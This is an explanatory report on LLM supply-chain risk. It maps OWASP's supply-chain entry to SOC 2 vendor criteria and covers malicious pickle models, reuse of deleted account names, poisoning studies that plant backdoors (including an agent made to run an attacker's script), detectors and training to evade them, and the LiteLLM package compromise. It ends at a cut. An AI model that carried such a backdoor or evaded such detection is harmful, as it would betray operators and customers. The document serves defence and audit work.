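# Supply-chain risk in LLM systems and SOC 2 vendor management: OWASP LLM03, CC9.1 and CC9.2

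## What OWASP's supply-chain entry and the SOC 2 criteria say

A large language model (LLM) is a model trained on a large amount of text that generates text in response to input. An LLM application is software that sends input to such a model and uses the output, for example a customer-service chatbot or a program that summarises contracts. Few of the companies that build these applications train their own model. They rent or download one and combine it with software, data and services made or run by others. Supply-chain risk is the risk that comes from these outside parts. One of them may contain a flaw, an attacker may have altered it, or its maker may stop offering it.

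OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, is a non-profit foundation that publishes guidance on software security. It ranks the supply chain among the ten main risks of LLM applications and describes what can go wrong with a model or a dataset. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) writes the criteria for SOC 2, an audit report that business customers often ask for before they trust a company with their data. Of these criteria, CC9.1 deals with business disruption and CC9.2 with vendors. They state in general terms what a company should achieve, and the AICPA settled them in 2017, before LLM applications were a business.

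### An invoice company and its suppliers

A hypothetical company that reads invoices for its customers helps illustrate the outside parts. Each customer forwards the bills it receives, and the company's application extracts the payee, amount, due date and bank account, then sends them to the customer's accounting software. The company promises in its contracts to keep the invoices confidential and to process each one within a working day.

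Six components of the application come from outsiders. Invoices with unusual layouts go to a model through a hosted API. The supplier runs that model, and the company reaches it over the internet without having a copy. Routine invoices go to an open-weight model, whose trained numbers (its weights) anyone can download, and which the company runs on its own servers. The company has modified that model with an adapter, a small set of extra weights that changes a model's behaviour. The most popular type of adapter is called LoRA, for "low-rank adaptation". A stranger published the company's adapter for reading financial documents. The company then fine-tuned the result, or trained it a little further, on a public dataset of labelled invoices. An open-source gateway package routes each request to one of the two models and holds the secret key for the hosted API. The last component is a tool server,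 which is outside software that a model can call to read data or take actions. This one connects to email so that the model can fetch invoices from a shared mailbox and write to a customer when a purchase order is missing.

Whoever makes or runs a component is a supplier, with or without a contract. The business behind the hosted API has signed a contract. The operator of the tool server has standard terms that somebody at the company clicked through. The people who published the adapter, the dataset and the gateway package have promised the company only what their licences contain, and the company may not know their real names.

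### OWASP's list and its 2025 entry

The OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications comes from the OWASP GenAI Security Project, which OWASP (2026) describes as a global open-source community and which now has more than 30,000 members. Volunteers drew up the early editions by brainstorming, voting and collecting comments from people who work in the field, according to OWASP (2024). Each entry describes a risk and gives mitigations and sample attacks. The list is advisory, so a company cannot pass or fail it.

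OWASP's *LLM03:2025 Supply Chain* begins by contrasting LLM applications with ordinary software, where the concern is flawed code and outdated dependencies. LLM applications share those risks, but they also use third-party models and datasets, which an attacker can tamper with or poison. Poisoning means altering training data so that the model learns something its user does not want. This can create a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. OWASP calls models "binary black boxes", and most of the entry depends on this claim. A reviewer can read source code line by line, but a model's weights are a very long list of numbers, and reading them reveals almost nothing about what the model will do.

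OWASP divides the risk into nine kinds. The right-hand column applies them to the invoice company.

| Kind of risk | What can happen | Where the invoice company meets it |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerable packages | Attackers exploit outdated or flawed software, with greater danger during model development or fine-tuning | Gateway package |
| Licensing | A licence restricts the use, distribution or sale of software or data | Dataset, adapter, gateway package |
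| Outdated models | Nobody maintains the model any longer, so security problems remain | Open-weight model |
| Vulnerable pre-trained model | Poisoned data or direct edits to the weights leave biases, backdoors or other malicious features | Open-weight model |
| Weak provenance | Documentation cannot guarantee who made a model; an attacker takes over or imitates a publisher's account | Open-weight model, adapter |
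| Malicious LoRA adapter | An adapter compromises a base model that was sound | Adapter |
| Shared development services | Attackers abuse services that merge models or convert their file formats | Adapter, if its author used one |
| Models on devices | Attackers exploit a device's firmware, or repackage an app with a tampered model | Nowhere: it runs no model on phones |
| Unclear terms and privacy policies | The operator of a model trains it on the application's data, or has used copyrighted material | Hosted model API |

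OWASP lists ten mitigations, described here in the order a company would need them. Before adopting a component, the company should vet the supplier, including its terms and privacy policy, and then keep checking for changes. It should red-team a candidate model (deliberately attack it) in its planned uses. OWASP warns against relying on published benchmarks instead, because a developer can fine-tune a model to pass them. The company should use only models from verifiable sources, and check signatures and file hashes (short fingerprints of a file) to confirm that nobody has swapped the file.

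Two mitigations are to keep a signed software bill of materials (SBOM), which is a machine-readable list of the components in a piece of software, and an inventory of licences. The rest apply to systems already in development or use. They are scanning for known vulnerabilities, setting a patching policy that keeps APIs and models on maintained versions, monitoring shared development environments, testing supplied models and data for anomalies, and encrypting models on devices and checking their integrity.

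These measures differ in maturity. Scanning and patching packages is decades-old practice, but when OWASP wrote the entry, it called bills of materials that cover models "an emerging area" and also described anomaly tests as "emerging". A company that adopted only the established measures would maintain its gateway package well but learn little about its adapter. The entry's thirteen sample attacks also mix real incidents with imagined ones.

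Two of the invoice company's exposures, the tool server and loss of service, have no row in the table. OWASP's first edition did cover outside tools. Its *LLM05* entry advised using only reputable plugins and gave the example of a flight-search plugin that sends users to scam links, and a separate entry covered plugin design. The 2025 edition dropped that separate entry, and its supply-chain text no longer mentions plugins. On loss of service, OWASP names "system failures" as a possible result of supply-chain weaknesses and warns against unmaintained models, but its concern there is security. If a supplier's hosted model went down for two days, or the supplier withdrew it, the invoice company would break its one-working-day promise, yet neither event fits any of the nine kinds.

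### Three numbers for one entry, and a new way of ranking

OWASP has renumbered the supply-chain entry in each major edition. It was LLM05, "Supply Chain Vulnerabilities", in the first edition, which OWASP released as version 1.0 on 1 August 2023 and version 1.1 on 16 October 2023. The 2025 edition, released on 18 November 2024, shortened the title and renumbered the entry LLM03:2025. The entry is LLM04:2026 in the 2026 edition, which OWASP (2026) posted at the start of August.

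The code LLM03 is therefore ambiguous. It meant Training Data Poisoning in 2023, and since August 2026 it has meant Excessive Agency, the risk of giving a model more tools, permissions or freedom than its job needs. In a security questionnaire, "LLM03" without a year could refer to any of three subjects.

The 2026 edition also changed the ranking method. Earlier lists relied on practitioners' judgement. According to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), the project this time also collected 7,714 incidents from public databases, 6,639 of which had enough detail to classify. The community vote counted for three-quarters of the ranking and the incidents for one-quarter.

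The two sources sometimes disagreed sharply. Voters put prompt injection first (this is an attack in which text that a model reads changes its behaviour against the developer's wishes), while the incident record alone would have left it out of the top ten. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* quotes OWASP's explanation: "Teams fight injection hard, so fewer clean exploits reach a public database". That may well be right, but it is hard to test, because the count would also be low if the attack were rarer than practitioners believe. Public databases probably also undercount supply-chain failures of the kind that matter here, because they routinely list flaws in named packages but not poisoned datasets that nobody has noticed.

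Supply chain fell from third place in 2025 to fourth in 2026 because Excessive Agency climbed from sixth to third, passing supply chain, poisoning and output handling, according to the rank table in HackerDNA's *OWASP LLM Top 10 (2026)*. Supply chain still ranks directly above poisoning, as it did in 2025. The change in rank doesn't suggest that OWASP thinks outside components have become safer.

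The entry has grown. SC Media, in an article produced with the OWASP project, reports that it covers third-party models, training data, adapters and model artifacts (the files in which a model is stored and shared) as well as conventional software dependencies. Invicti notes that it now includes "artifact-trust failure", which means trusting such a file without good grounds. Conversion services and the software that runs models were already in the 2025 entry or its examples, but HackerDNA, a company that teaches hacking, describes two newer topics. The first is file formats. A model saved in Python's pickle format can run an attacker's code as soon as someone loads it, and OWASP adds that safer formats reduce this danger without removing it. The second is "slopsquatting", in which an attacker registers a plausible package name that a coding assistant has invented, so that the next developer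 who accepts the assistant's suggestion installs the attacker's code.

According to Invicti, OWASP's LLM Top 10 covers models used as components inside an application, while a separate Top 10 for Agentic Applications, first published in December 2025, covers models that use tools to take actions with downstream consequences. The invoice company needs both lists because its model only extracts numbers from most invoices but can also send email through the tool server.

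### What SOC 2 is

A SOC 2 (System and Organization Controls 2) report is an accountant's opinion on the controls of a service company, which accountants call the service organization. The AICPA's Assurance Services Executive Committee sets the criteria. An independent certified public accountant hired by the company examines it against those criteria and signs the opinion, and the AICPA does not issue the report.

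The AICPA's *2017 Trust Services Criteria for Security, Availability, Processing Integrity, Confidentiality, and Privacy* (2020) defines five categories of criteria. Security is protection against unauthorised access, disclosure and damage. Availability means that systems can be used when needed, though the category sets no minimum level of performance. Processing integrity means that processing is complete, valid, accurate, timely and authorised. Confidentiality covers any information the company must protect as confidential, while privacy covers only personal information.

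A report need not include all five categories, and the choice matters for LLM applications. Suppose the adapter has a backdoor that makes the invoice company's model return the wrong bank account for certain payees. That is most obviously a failure of processing integrity. If the supplier's report left that category out, the customer would have less relevant evidence, though still some, because the AICPA lists incorrect processing among the things that security controls prevent or detect.

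CC9.1 and CC9.2 belong to the common criteria, which apply to all five SOC 2 categories. Security uses only the common criteria, and the other four categories add their own. A SOC 2 examination therefore normally covers disruption and vendors, whichever categories a company picks.

Readers new to SOC 2 often confuse criteria, points of focus and controls. A criterion is an outcome the company must achieve, a point of focus is guidance on what may show that it has done so, and a control is what the company does. Under CC9.2, for instance, the criterion is that the company manages the risks from its vendors, and one point of focus is that it assigns responsibility for those risks. The invoice company's control might be that its head of security reviews and signs the vendor list every January.

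Companies have to meet the CC9.2 criterion, but its points of focus are optional, so two companies can both satisfy it and manage their suppliers quite differently. The AICPA states that nobody has to assess whether a company addresses each point of focus, and the company may adapt them or use others. The audit firm Linford & Co reports that many of its clients have only a few of the vendor points in place as controls, and that some have devised different controls.

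Companies still report against the AICPA's *2017 Trust Services Criteria (With Revised Points of Focus – 2022)* (2023), which remains in force. The 2022 revision changed the guidance but not the criteria (Colby, 2023, *Trust Services Criteria (TSCs) for SOC 2 Reports*). The AICPA published a draft replacement on 28 October 2026.

In a Type 1 SOC 2 report, the accountant gives an opinion on whether the controls, as designed at a given date, could meet the criteria. A Type 2 report also covers how the controls worked over a period, and it describes the accountant's tests and their results. For the January review, either type would establish whether the company has a sensible procedure, but only a Type 2 report would establish whether anyone followed it.

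The criteria deliberately leave open how much protection is enough. The AICPA explains that a company's objectives in a SOC 2 examination are its commitments to customers and the requirements its system must meet. The invoice company's promises of confidentiality and one-day processing are therefore part of the standard it faces. If it had promised processing within a month, a two-day outage at its model supplier would hardly matter.

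### The wording of CC9.1 and CC9.2

CC9.1 requires that a company "identifies, selects, and develops risk mitigation activities" for "risks arising from potential business disruptions". The AICPA attaches two points of focus, one on policies, procedures, communications and "alternative processing solutions" for responding to and recovering from security events that disrupt the business, and the other on insurance against the financial loss. The criterion is broader than this guidance because it covers potential disruptions from any cause, including an outage at the hosted model API that no attacker caused. The invoice company would need to plan a response to such an outage in advance, perhaps sending all invoices to the open-weight model or to human clerks. The criterion does not require it to keep a second supplier.

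CC9.2 is one sentence: "The entity assesses and manages risks associated with vendors and business partners." It requires companies to do both. A company that fills in a risk questionnaire about each vendor and then does nothing with the answers has assessed the risks but hasn't managed them.

The guidance here is much longer. Linford & Co counts thirteen points of focus in the 2022 version, of which nine apply to every report and four only where confidentiality or privacy is in scope. A company following them sets requirements for its vendors, inventories them and ranks them by risk, names someone responsible, agrees how to deal with problems, reviews performance, and has a procedure for ending the arrangement, which may include getting its data back. The 2022 revision added a point about vulnerabilities that arise from vendors, including their access to the company's systems. For the invoice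 company, that point applies most directly to the tool server, which can reach its mailbox.

### Joining the two documents

Neither criterion mentions models, datasets or adapters, and OWASP has not linked its supply-chain entry to them either. The 2026 edition has an appendix that maps its ten risks to nine other frameworks, but SOC 2 is not one of them. Invicti lists the nine as three MITRE catalogues of attacks and software weaknesses, two documents on AI risk from the US standards institute NIST, three other OWASP projects, and the Cloud Security Alliance's AI Controls Matrix. Any table that matches the supply-chain entry to CC9.2 is therefore somebody's interpretation, which an auditor does not have to accept.

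Much of that interpretation depends on the word "vendors". The hosted API's supplier is a vendor on any reading, but it is less clear whether the person who published the adapter is one. Most of the guidance under CC9.2 assumes that the two parties agree service levels and have a channel for complaints, and that one of them can terminate the relationship. Someone who uploaded a file and never heard of the invoice company has no such relationship with it, which favours a narrow reading of "vendors".

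However, the risk that CC9.2 is meant to control is the same whether or not the organization pays the supplier, and some of the AICPA's guidance extends beyond contracts. The audit firm Baker Tilly describes one of the 2022 additions as covering vulnerabilities from vendors, business partners "and other third parties".

An auditor who takes the narrow view can still ask about the adapter under other SOC 2 criteria. The current change management criterion, CC8.1, covers software and data that a company "develops or acquires" and requires the company to test and approve changes before implementing them. The company would then have to show how it tested the adapter, but not what it knows about the person who made it.

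## Models, adapters and datasets taken from others

An adapter published by a stranger can harm the invoice company in two unrelated ways. Loading the file may run an attacker's code on the company's server. Or the file may contain no malicious code but have weights that make the model do something its user does not want, such as returning the wrong bank account. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) makes the same distinction and treats malware scanning as the first defence against hidden code. Scanning does not detect altered weights, because there is no hidden code to find.

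### Files that run code when loaded

A trained model is held in memory as a set of connected objects: layers, settings, and millions or billions of numbers. To share it, a developer has to save these objects to a file from which another computer can rebuild them. Python's long-standing tool for this is pickle. A pickle file consists of instructions for rebuilding the objects, which is a security risk because those instructions can run malicious code when the file is loaded.

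*DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes how Python loads a pickle file by following its instructions in order. Most of them create or arrange ordinary data, but some import a function from the software installed on the machine, and others call that function with inputs from the file. Pickle needs this freedom to rebuild complicated objects, but an attacker can use it to import a function that runs operating-system commands and call it with a command of their own. The command runs during loading, before anybody has sent the model any text, and with the loading program's permissions.

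Safetensors and GGUF are newer formats that hold only data in a fixed layout. A safetensors file contains numbers and their labels, and the format has no way to express an instruction to import a function and call it. Pickle is still common. Qin and colleagues examined 10,023 repositories on Hugging Face, the largest public site for sharing models. Each was less than a year old and had more than 1,000 downloads a month. They found pickle files in 929 (9.3%). The publishers included OpenAI, NVIDIA and IBM, so a pickle file is poor evidence that a publisher is dishonest.

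Safetensors makes it safe to read a model's weights, but a poisoned model works just as well in safetensors as in pickle. A model repository can also contain configuration files and code, as Saraf and Balassiano note in *Model Namespace Reuse* (2025), and a company that runs the publisher's code takes much the same risk as one that loads the publisher's pickle file.

If a model exists only as a pickle file, the company can use a restricted loader, which allows only functions on an approved list. PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, includes one. Restricted loaders also block some harmless models. Qin and colleagues report that PickleBall, a restricted loader from a research group, rejected 51 of 252 harmless models.

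### How well scanners find malicious files

The alternative is to scan the file before loading it. In *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do*, Ali and Case (2026) collected 145,000 models uploaded to three public sites between 25 March and 5 May 2026. They confirmed 41 as malicious, all on Hugging Face, or roughly one in 2,600 of the models they collected from that site.

One of the 41 was presented as a language model with about 300 megabytes of weights, but its weights file was only 10.2 kilobytes. The file opened a reverse shell, a connection that gives an attacker a command line on the victim's machine. Users downloaded it 108 times in three days, and none of the site's scanners flagged it. Comparing the two sizes would have shown that something was wrong.

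Ali and Case compared four existing scanners with their own tool, ModelShield. The existing scanners inspect a file without running it, mostly by looking for functions on a list of dangerous ones. ModelShield loads and runs the model in an isolated process and monitors its system calls.

| Scanner | Missed, of the 41 malicious models found online | Missed, of 84 malicious files in a research collection | False alarms, of 252 harmless files |
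|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 29 (71%) | 9 (11%) | 16 (6%) |
| PickleScan | 18 (44%) | 5 (6%) | 16 (6%) |
| Fickling | 8 (20%) | 82 (98%) | 252 (100%) |
| ModelAudit | 3 (7%) | 2 (2%) | 91 (36%) |
| ModelShield | 0, by construction | 37 (44%) | 0 |

ModelShield's zero in the first column means little, because ModelShield itself found the 41 models. To check this, Ali and Case ran the other scanners on 10,000 of the models. Those scanners flagged 565 files, of which 8 were malicious, and ModelShield had caught 5 of the 8. Somebody therefore had to look at about 70 harmless files for each malicious one.

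Most of the 37 misses in the research collection are of little concern, because 23 of the files did nothing harmful when run, often just printing a message. Others needed Windows or a software package that the test machine lacked. The Windows cases do expose a weakness of the method, since a tool that judges a file by its behaviour on one machine can miss an attack written for another.

Qin and colleagues tested three of the same scanners on 1,051 pickle models, 92 of them malicious. ModelScan failed to finish on a fifth of the files and passed seven malicious ones as safe. PickleScan caught every malicious file it could read, but it could not open the packaging of seven others, and it raised false alarms on 28.7% of harmless models. Qin and colleagues' own scanner, DITTO, traces how a file would use each suspicious function and uses a language model to judge the result. It caught all 92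 malicious models and raised false alarms on 0.7% of harmless ones. With a different language model, GPT-4.1-nano, it missed 24 malicious models, all of them demonstrations that did no damage.

Fickling missed 82 of 84 malicious files in Ali and Case's test and about 1% in Qin and colleagues' test, although most of the malicious files in both tests came from the same collection. The most likely explanation is that the two groups used different versions or settings, or counted crashes and warnings differently. A company that relies on a scanner should probably try it on a few known malicious files in its own set-up before quoting anyone's detection rate.

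Hugging Face scans uploaded files and displays a label, but a rule of using only models with a good label gives a company less protection than it seems to. Qin and colleagues inspected all 21 pickle files in their sample that were labeled "unsafe" and found nothing malicious. False "Safe" labels matter more. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (2025) reports that the site showed "Safe" for malicious files in the Skops format because none of its scanners could read that format. A "Safe" label may therefore mean only that no scanner found anything, including scanners that could not read the file.

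### How a trusted name comes to point at a stranger's file

A company usually chooses a file by name, and a scanner examines whichever file the company downloads. An attacker who can attach a trusted name to a different file can therefore get the company to download it without breaking into anything.

The simplest way for an attacker to impersonate a known publisher is to open an account with a similar name. An attacker can also reuse the name of a model that is no longer available. OWASP gives the example of WizardLM, a popular model. After it disappeared from public sites, an attacker published a fake version under the same name that contained malware.

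Saraf and Balassiano of Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' security research team, described a method in which the attacker uses a model's exact name instead of a similar one. Hugging Face identifies a model by an account name and a model name. Suppose the invoice company's adapter is "LedgerLab/invoice-reader", and the company's software fetches whatever Hugging Face stores under that name. If LedgerLab deletes its account, anyone can register the account name. The new owner uploads a file called "invoice-reader", and the company's software fetches it the next time it runs.

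In that case the company would notice an interruption, because the model is unavailable between the deletion and the new registration. There may be no interruption if LedgerLab first transfers the adapter to another account, perhaps after a takeover. Hugging Face then redirects requests from the old name to the new one, and the company's software keeps working. If LedgerLab later deletes its old account and a stranger registers the name, the stranger's file takes precedence over the redirect, without anyone at the company changing anything or seeing an error.

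Saraf and Balassiano tested this on Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry, large cloud platforms that both offered customers Hugging Face models whose owners' accounts no longer existed. For each platform, they registered one of these account names, uploaded a model that opened a reverse shell, and deployed it through the platform's own catalogue. Both times they gained access to the environment running the model, which on Google's platform was a container with limited reach. They reported the problem to Google in February 2025, and Google now scans daily for models whose owners' accounts are gone and blocks their deployment. They also found reusable names written into thousands of open-source projects, which Google's scans do not protect.

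A company avoids most of this by keeping its own copy of the file and checking its hash, so that a new file under the old name fails the check. The case also matters for CC9.2, because a vendor list that named "LedgerLab" as the adapter's source would still look correct after someone else had taken over the name.

### Models whose behaviour someone has altered

Attackers can change what a model does without putting any code in its file. The most direct method is to edit the weights. OWASP mentions ROME, a technique for changing particular facts in a trained model, and PoisonGPT, a 2023 demonstration in which researchers edited a model's parameters to make it spread false news, then uploaded it to Hugging Face. Poisoning is less direct because the attacker relies on someone else's training process to alter the weights.

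Adapters deserve particular suspicion because they are small and people swap them casually. A model's layers consist largely of big tables of numbers. A LoRA adapter leaves each table W unchanged but adds the product of two narrow tables, B and A, when the model runs, so the model computes with W + BA. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains nearly 17 million numbers. With a width of 8, B and A together contain about 65,000, yet their product can change the value the model uses for every number in W. The invoice company could verify the hash of a sound open-weight model and still run a compromised model once it applies a malicious adapter.

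Merging creates a similar gap. A developer combines the weights of two or more models into a new one, for example by averaging, and the tests that the original models passed were not run on the result. Merged models have topped a public leaderboard, and OWASP warns that attackers can use merging to get around reviews.

Conversion services change a model from one format to another, typically from pickle to safetensors. A company might use one as a precaution, to avoid pickle, but whoever controls the service can change the model's weights and still return a valid safetensors file. OWASP cites a working attack on such a service, published by the security company HiddenLayer.

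### How few poisoned documents are enough

Researchers used to assume that an attacker had to control some percentage of a model's training data, which would make larger models harder to poison. A model with 13 billion parameters might train on 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), and 0.1% of that would be about 155,000 documents of the length used in the experiments below.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, tested the assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, giving larger models proportionally more data, and scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the data at random. They also varied the amount of clean data and ran each configuration three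 times, training 72 models in total.

Each poisoned document began as ordinary text, continued with a trigger phrase and ended in random tokens. The aim was to create a backdoor that made the model produce gibberish whenever the trigger appeared and write normally otherwise. The team measured this by comparing the perplexity of text generated with and without the trigger. Perplexity is high when text is improbable, and an increase above 50 meant visibly broken text.

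The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, and the increase passed 200 by the end of training. For the largest model, those 250 documents were 0.00016% of the training tokens. The attack's success depended on the number of poisoned documents the model had trained on, and twenty times as much clean data did not weaken it.

The same pattern held in fine-tuning, which the invoice company did with a public dataset. The team trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open-weight model, to refuse harmful requests, but included some poisoned examples in which a trigger led the model to comply. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the attack's success, so the company can't rely on the size of a public dataset for protection. The experiment didn't test how many poisoned examples it would take to make a model misread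 a bank account, which may be harder to teach than gibberish.

Souly and colleagues left open whether the backdoor survives the further training that developers use after pretraining to make a model follow instructions and behave safely. In one of their experiments, continued training on clean data weakened a backdoor that switched the model's output from English to German.

Later results are mixed. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned. They then trained the models on clean data to act as agents that type commands on a computer. The backdoor made the agent download and run a script from the attacker's server. One trigger was a rare string of punctuation marks, which an attacker would have to plant somewhere the agent reads. The other was an ordinary file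 path containing a particular company's name.

The backdoor survived in tests that ran each prompt 32 times and counted a success if the agent issued the command at least once. With the ordinary trigger, the success rate was 92.7% for the largest model, 51.9% for the middle one and 13.1% for the smallest. With the rare string, it was only 10.5% for the largest model. The poison came to about 100 million tokens, against 420,000 in the 250 documents of the earlier study, so the results are not directly comparable. However, Hu and colleagues found some remaining effect at a poisoning rate of 0.0005%, which is close to the earlier amount.

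By contrast, *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) found that larger models kept less of the poison's effect. The poison consisted of comments in public discussions, meant to make models prefer one named entity to another. After instruction training, a model with 65 million parameters kept about 40% of the effect, while models with 709 million and 1.3 billion kept less than 15%. A general preference is perhaps easier to train away than a rule tied to a trigger, because ordinary training examples are more likely to contradict it. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) adds that a model's sensitivity to poison depends on how far training has progressed as well as on its size. The figure of 250 is best read as the result for one simple backdoor in models of up to 13 billion parameters, but it does show that an attacker may need very little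 poison.

### What backdoor detectors find

If a few hundred documents can be enough to create a backdoor, the company would want to check the finished model for one. Detection methods have improved quickly but still miss a lot.

Microsoft's scanner relies on models memorising some of their training data. It prompts the model with the formatting markers that normally open a conversation, which often makes a poisoned model reproduce fragments of the poisoned examples, including the trigger. The scanner then picks out recurring strings and tests each one for signs of a trigger. A true trigger tends to draw the model's attention away from the rest of the prompt and make its output unusually predictable. Partial triggers often work too, which narrows the search. In tests summarised in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the scanner missed 5 of 41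 poisoned models and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones.

Those were favourable conditions, because Microsoft acknowledges that the method works best on triggers that produce a fixed response. It also depends on the trigger appearing in what the model has memorised. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a backdoor triggered by obsessive enthusiasm for a fictional series, with no fixed phrase. Only one of 512 samples drawn from the model without a prompt had anything to do with the backdoor. A backdoor triggered by invoices from a certain sort of payee would also have no fixed phrase.

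In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built about 800 backdoored models, with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters, and tested whether a defender could recover the trigger. Gradient-based prompt searches never found it, and instead found generic strings that break many models' safety training. Trying about 24,000 candidate strings one at a time ranked the real trigger first in 14 of 28 cases. This result overstates what a defender could do in practice, because the researchers had included the real trigger among the candidates and the defender knew what harmful behaviour to look for.

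An attacker who knows how a detector works can train a backdoor to evade it. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) describes a way to read the trigger from the weights without running the model. On two small models, the method recovered part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors. It recovered none of 16 when the attacker arranged the training to avoid the inspected layers, and the evasion had no downside for the attacker.

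Another approach is to monitor a running model and try to detect when a backdoor activates. *Compositional Threat Analysis* cites detectors that read a model's internal activity and separated normal from backdoored behaviour almost perfectly in controlled experiments, but warns that a new model family or an attacker who trains against the detector could defeat them. *LoRAScan* (2026), which was tested on 75 adapters, monitors a small share of the places where an adapter changes the model and rejects prompts that cause unusual spikes there. The invoice company could run something like this beside its own model, but it could not use any of these methods on the hosted model because they all require access to the weights or to the model's internal activity.

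### What a benchmark or a company's own test can show

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with known answers, and the score is the share that a model gets right. The questions do not contain a backdoor's trigger, so a backdoored model answers them normally, and a competent attack should leave its score good. Hu and colleagues measured an average of 58.5% for their poisoned 4-billion-parameter models and 58.3% for the clean one.

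The models in *ToxScreen* also stayed within about 2.5 percentage points of clean ones on average, except on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, where some moved by up to 10 points. Hughes and colleagues suggest that defenders look for such shifts. This is reasonable for a developer, who can train a clean version for comparison. The invoice company has no clean version of the adapter it downloaded, so it would not know what score to expect.

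An attacker who knows which benchmark a buyer will consult can also tune a model to score well on it. OWASP describes a model whose maker tuned it to do well on insurance questions and safety benchmarks but left in a few targeted triggers. The good scores then make buyers more likely to adopt the backdoored model.

Testing on the company's own work is more useful, partly because an attacker is less likely to have prepared for it. Suppose the company runs 1,000 past invoices through the model and every bank account is correct. If the true error rate were 0.3%, a clean result would have only about a 5% chance, so the company can be fairly confident that the rate is lower. The company would also learn whether the adapter reads its customers' layouts properly, and it might discover crude tampering or a bias that affects many payees.

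Such a test can also expose some backdoors, because a trigger made of ordinary text may well occur in ordinary invoices. The company can improve its chances by including every large payee. It can also run each invoice several times, since the rare-string results of Hu and colleagues suggest that a backdoor may fire only occasionally. The company need not guess the trigger exactly. Hughes and colleagues trained one model to respond to phrases referring to Joe Biden, and the names of Donald Trump and Barack Obama set off the same behaviour up to 97% of the time.

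The 0.3% figure, however, holds only for invoices like those in the test. The application reads documents from outsiders, so whoever planted a rare trigger could print it on an invoice and email it to the shared mailbox. Testing more past invoices would not reveal the trigger, because none would contain it. The company can reduce the harm with a check outside the model, such as holding any invoice whose bank account differs from the one the payee last used. This check works whether the cause is a backdoor, a forged invoice or an accidental misreading, so the company can use it without knowing whether the adapter is clean.

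### Licences on datasets

Testing a model cannot show whether its maker had permission to use the training data. If the public invoice dataset is licensed only for research, the invoice company may be breaking that licence every time it processes a customer's bill, even if the model works perfectly.

An unsuitable licence also costs more to remedy for a dataset than for software. A company can replace a software package, but it cannot take a dataset out of a trained model, because training spreads the data's influence across the weights. In practice, it would go back to the model as it was before fine-tuning and train again on other data. That requires a copy of the earlier model and a record of which dataset went into which version.

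The same question applies indirectly to the adapter, because its author trained it on financial documents that the company has never seen. The adapter's licence may be generous, but its author cannot grant rights that they do not have. In the licence inventory that OWASP recommends, the company might have to record the adapter's training data as "unknown", and then decide whether it is willing to build a paid service on the adapter.

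## Software packages, plugins and tool servers

Unlike the adapter, the invoice company's gateway package is source code that anyone can read before installing. But few companies reread a package at every update, and an attacker who breaks into the maker's release process can reach everyone who installs the next version. This happened twice in 2026 to LiteLLM, a popular open-source gateway that lets an application call models from many suppliers in the same way. Developers usually get it from the Python Package Index (PyPI), the main public site for sharing Python packages.

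### From a security scanner to the gateway

The first attack began with another program, Trivy, an open-source vulnerability scanner made by Aqua Security. According to Aqua Security's *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026), attackers exploited a misconfiguration in Trivy's build automation in late February 2026 and took a privileged access token. The Trivy team disclosed the break-in on 1 March and replaced its credentials but missed some, and the attackers kept their access.

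On 19 March the attackers published a malicious version of Trivy. They also redirected 76 of the 77 version tags of the component that runs Trivy in automated builds. A version tag is a label that points to a particular state of the code, and whoever controls the repository can move it. Customers who requested a version several years old therefore received new, malicious code. The malware ran before the real scan, which then finished normally, so customers had no obvious sign of a problem.

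LiteLLM ran Trivy in its build pipeline, the automated system that tests and publishes each release. *Security Townhall Updates* (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026) explains what went wrong. LiteLLM had not fixed which version of Trivy the pipeline used. All the pipeline's steps shared one environment, which held the credentials for publishing releases as long-lived secrets, so Trivy could read them even though it only needed to read the code.

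On 24 March someone used the stolen credentials to upload LiteLLM 1.82.7, and soon afterwards 1.82.8, directly to PyPI. The code on GitHub stayed clean, so a customer who reviewed it would have found nothing. The malware collected passwords, cloud logins and other keys from the machine and sent them to a web address that resembled LiteLLM's own. In version 1.82.8 it ran whenever Python started, even for programs that didn't use LiteLLM.

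### How long the releases were available, and who noticed

LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) gives the exposure as about 40 minutes, starting at 10:39 UTC. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives 2 hours and 32 minutes between upload and quarantine, and more than 119,000 downloads. PyPI's figure is probably more accurate, because PyPI carried out the quarantine and 40 minutes seems too short for that many downloads. People and automated systems install LiteLLM about 1,700 times a minute, so 40 minutes would account for only 68,000 downloads even if every install fetched the newest version. The difference matters little to a company checking its own systems, because LiteLLM advises anyone who installed or upgraded the package with pip between 10:39 and 16:00 UTC that day to treat themselves as possibly affected.

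The discovery was partly luck. According to FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026), one of the company's engineers was using Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, and a plugin running inside it had fetched LiteLLM as a dependency. The malware started a new copy of Python, which ran the malware again, and this repeated until the machine crashed. FutureSearch considers this a bug in the malware. Without the crash, the attack might have gone unnoticed for much longer. PyPI received its first report 79 minutes after the upload and 13 reports in all.

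### The harm at Mercor

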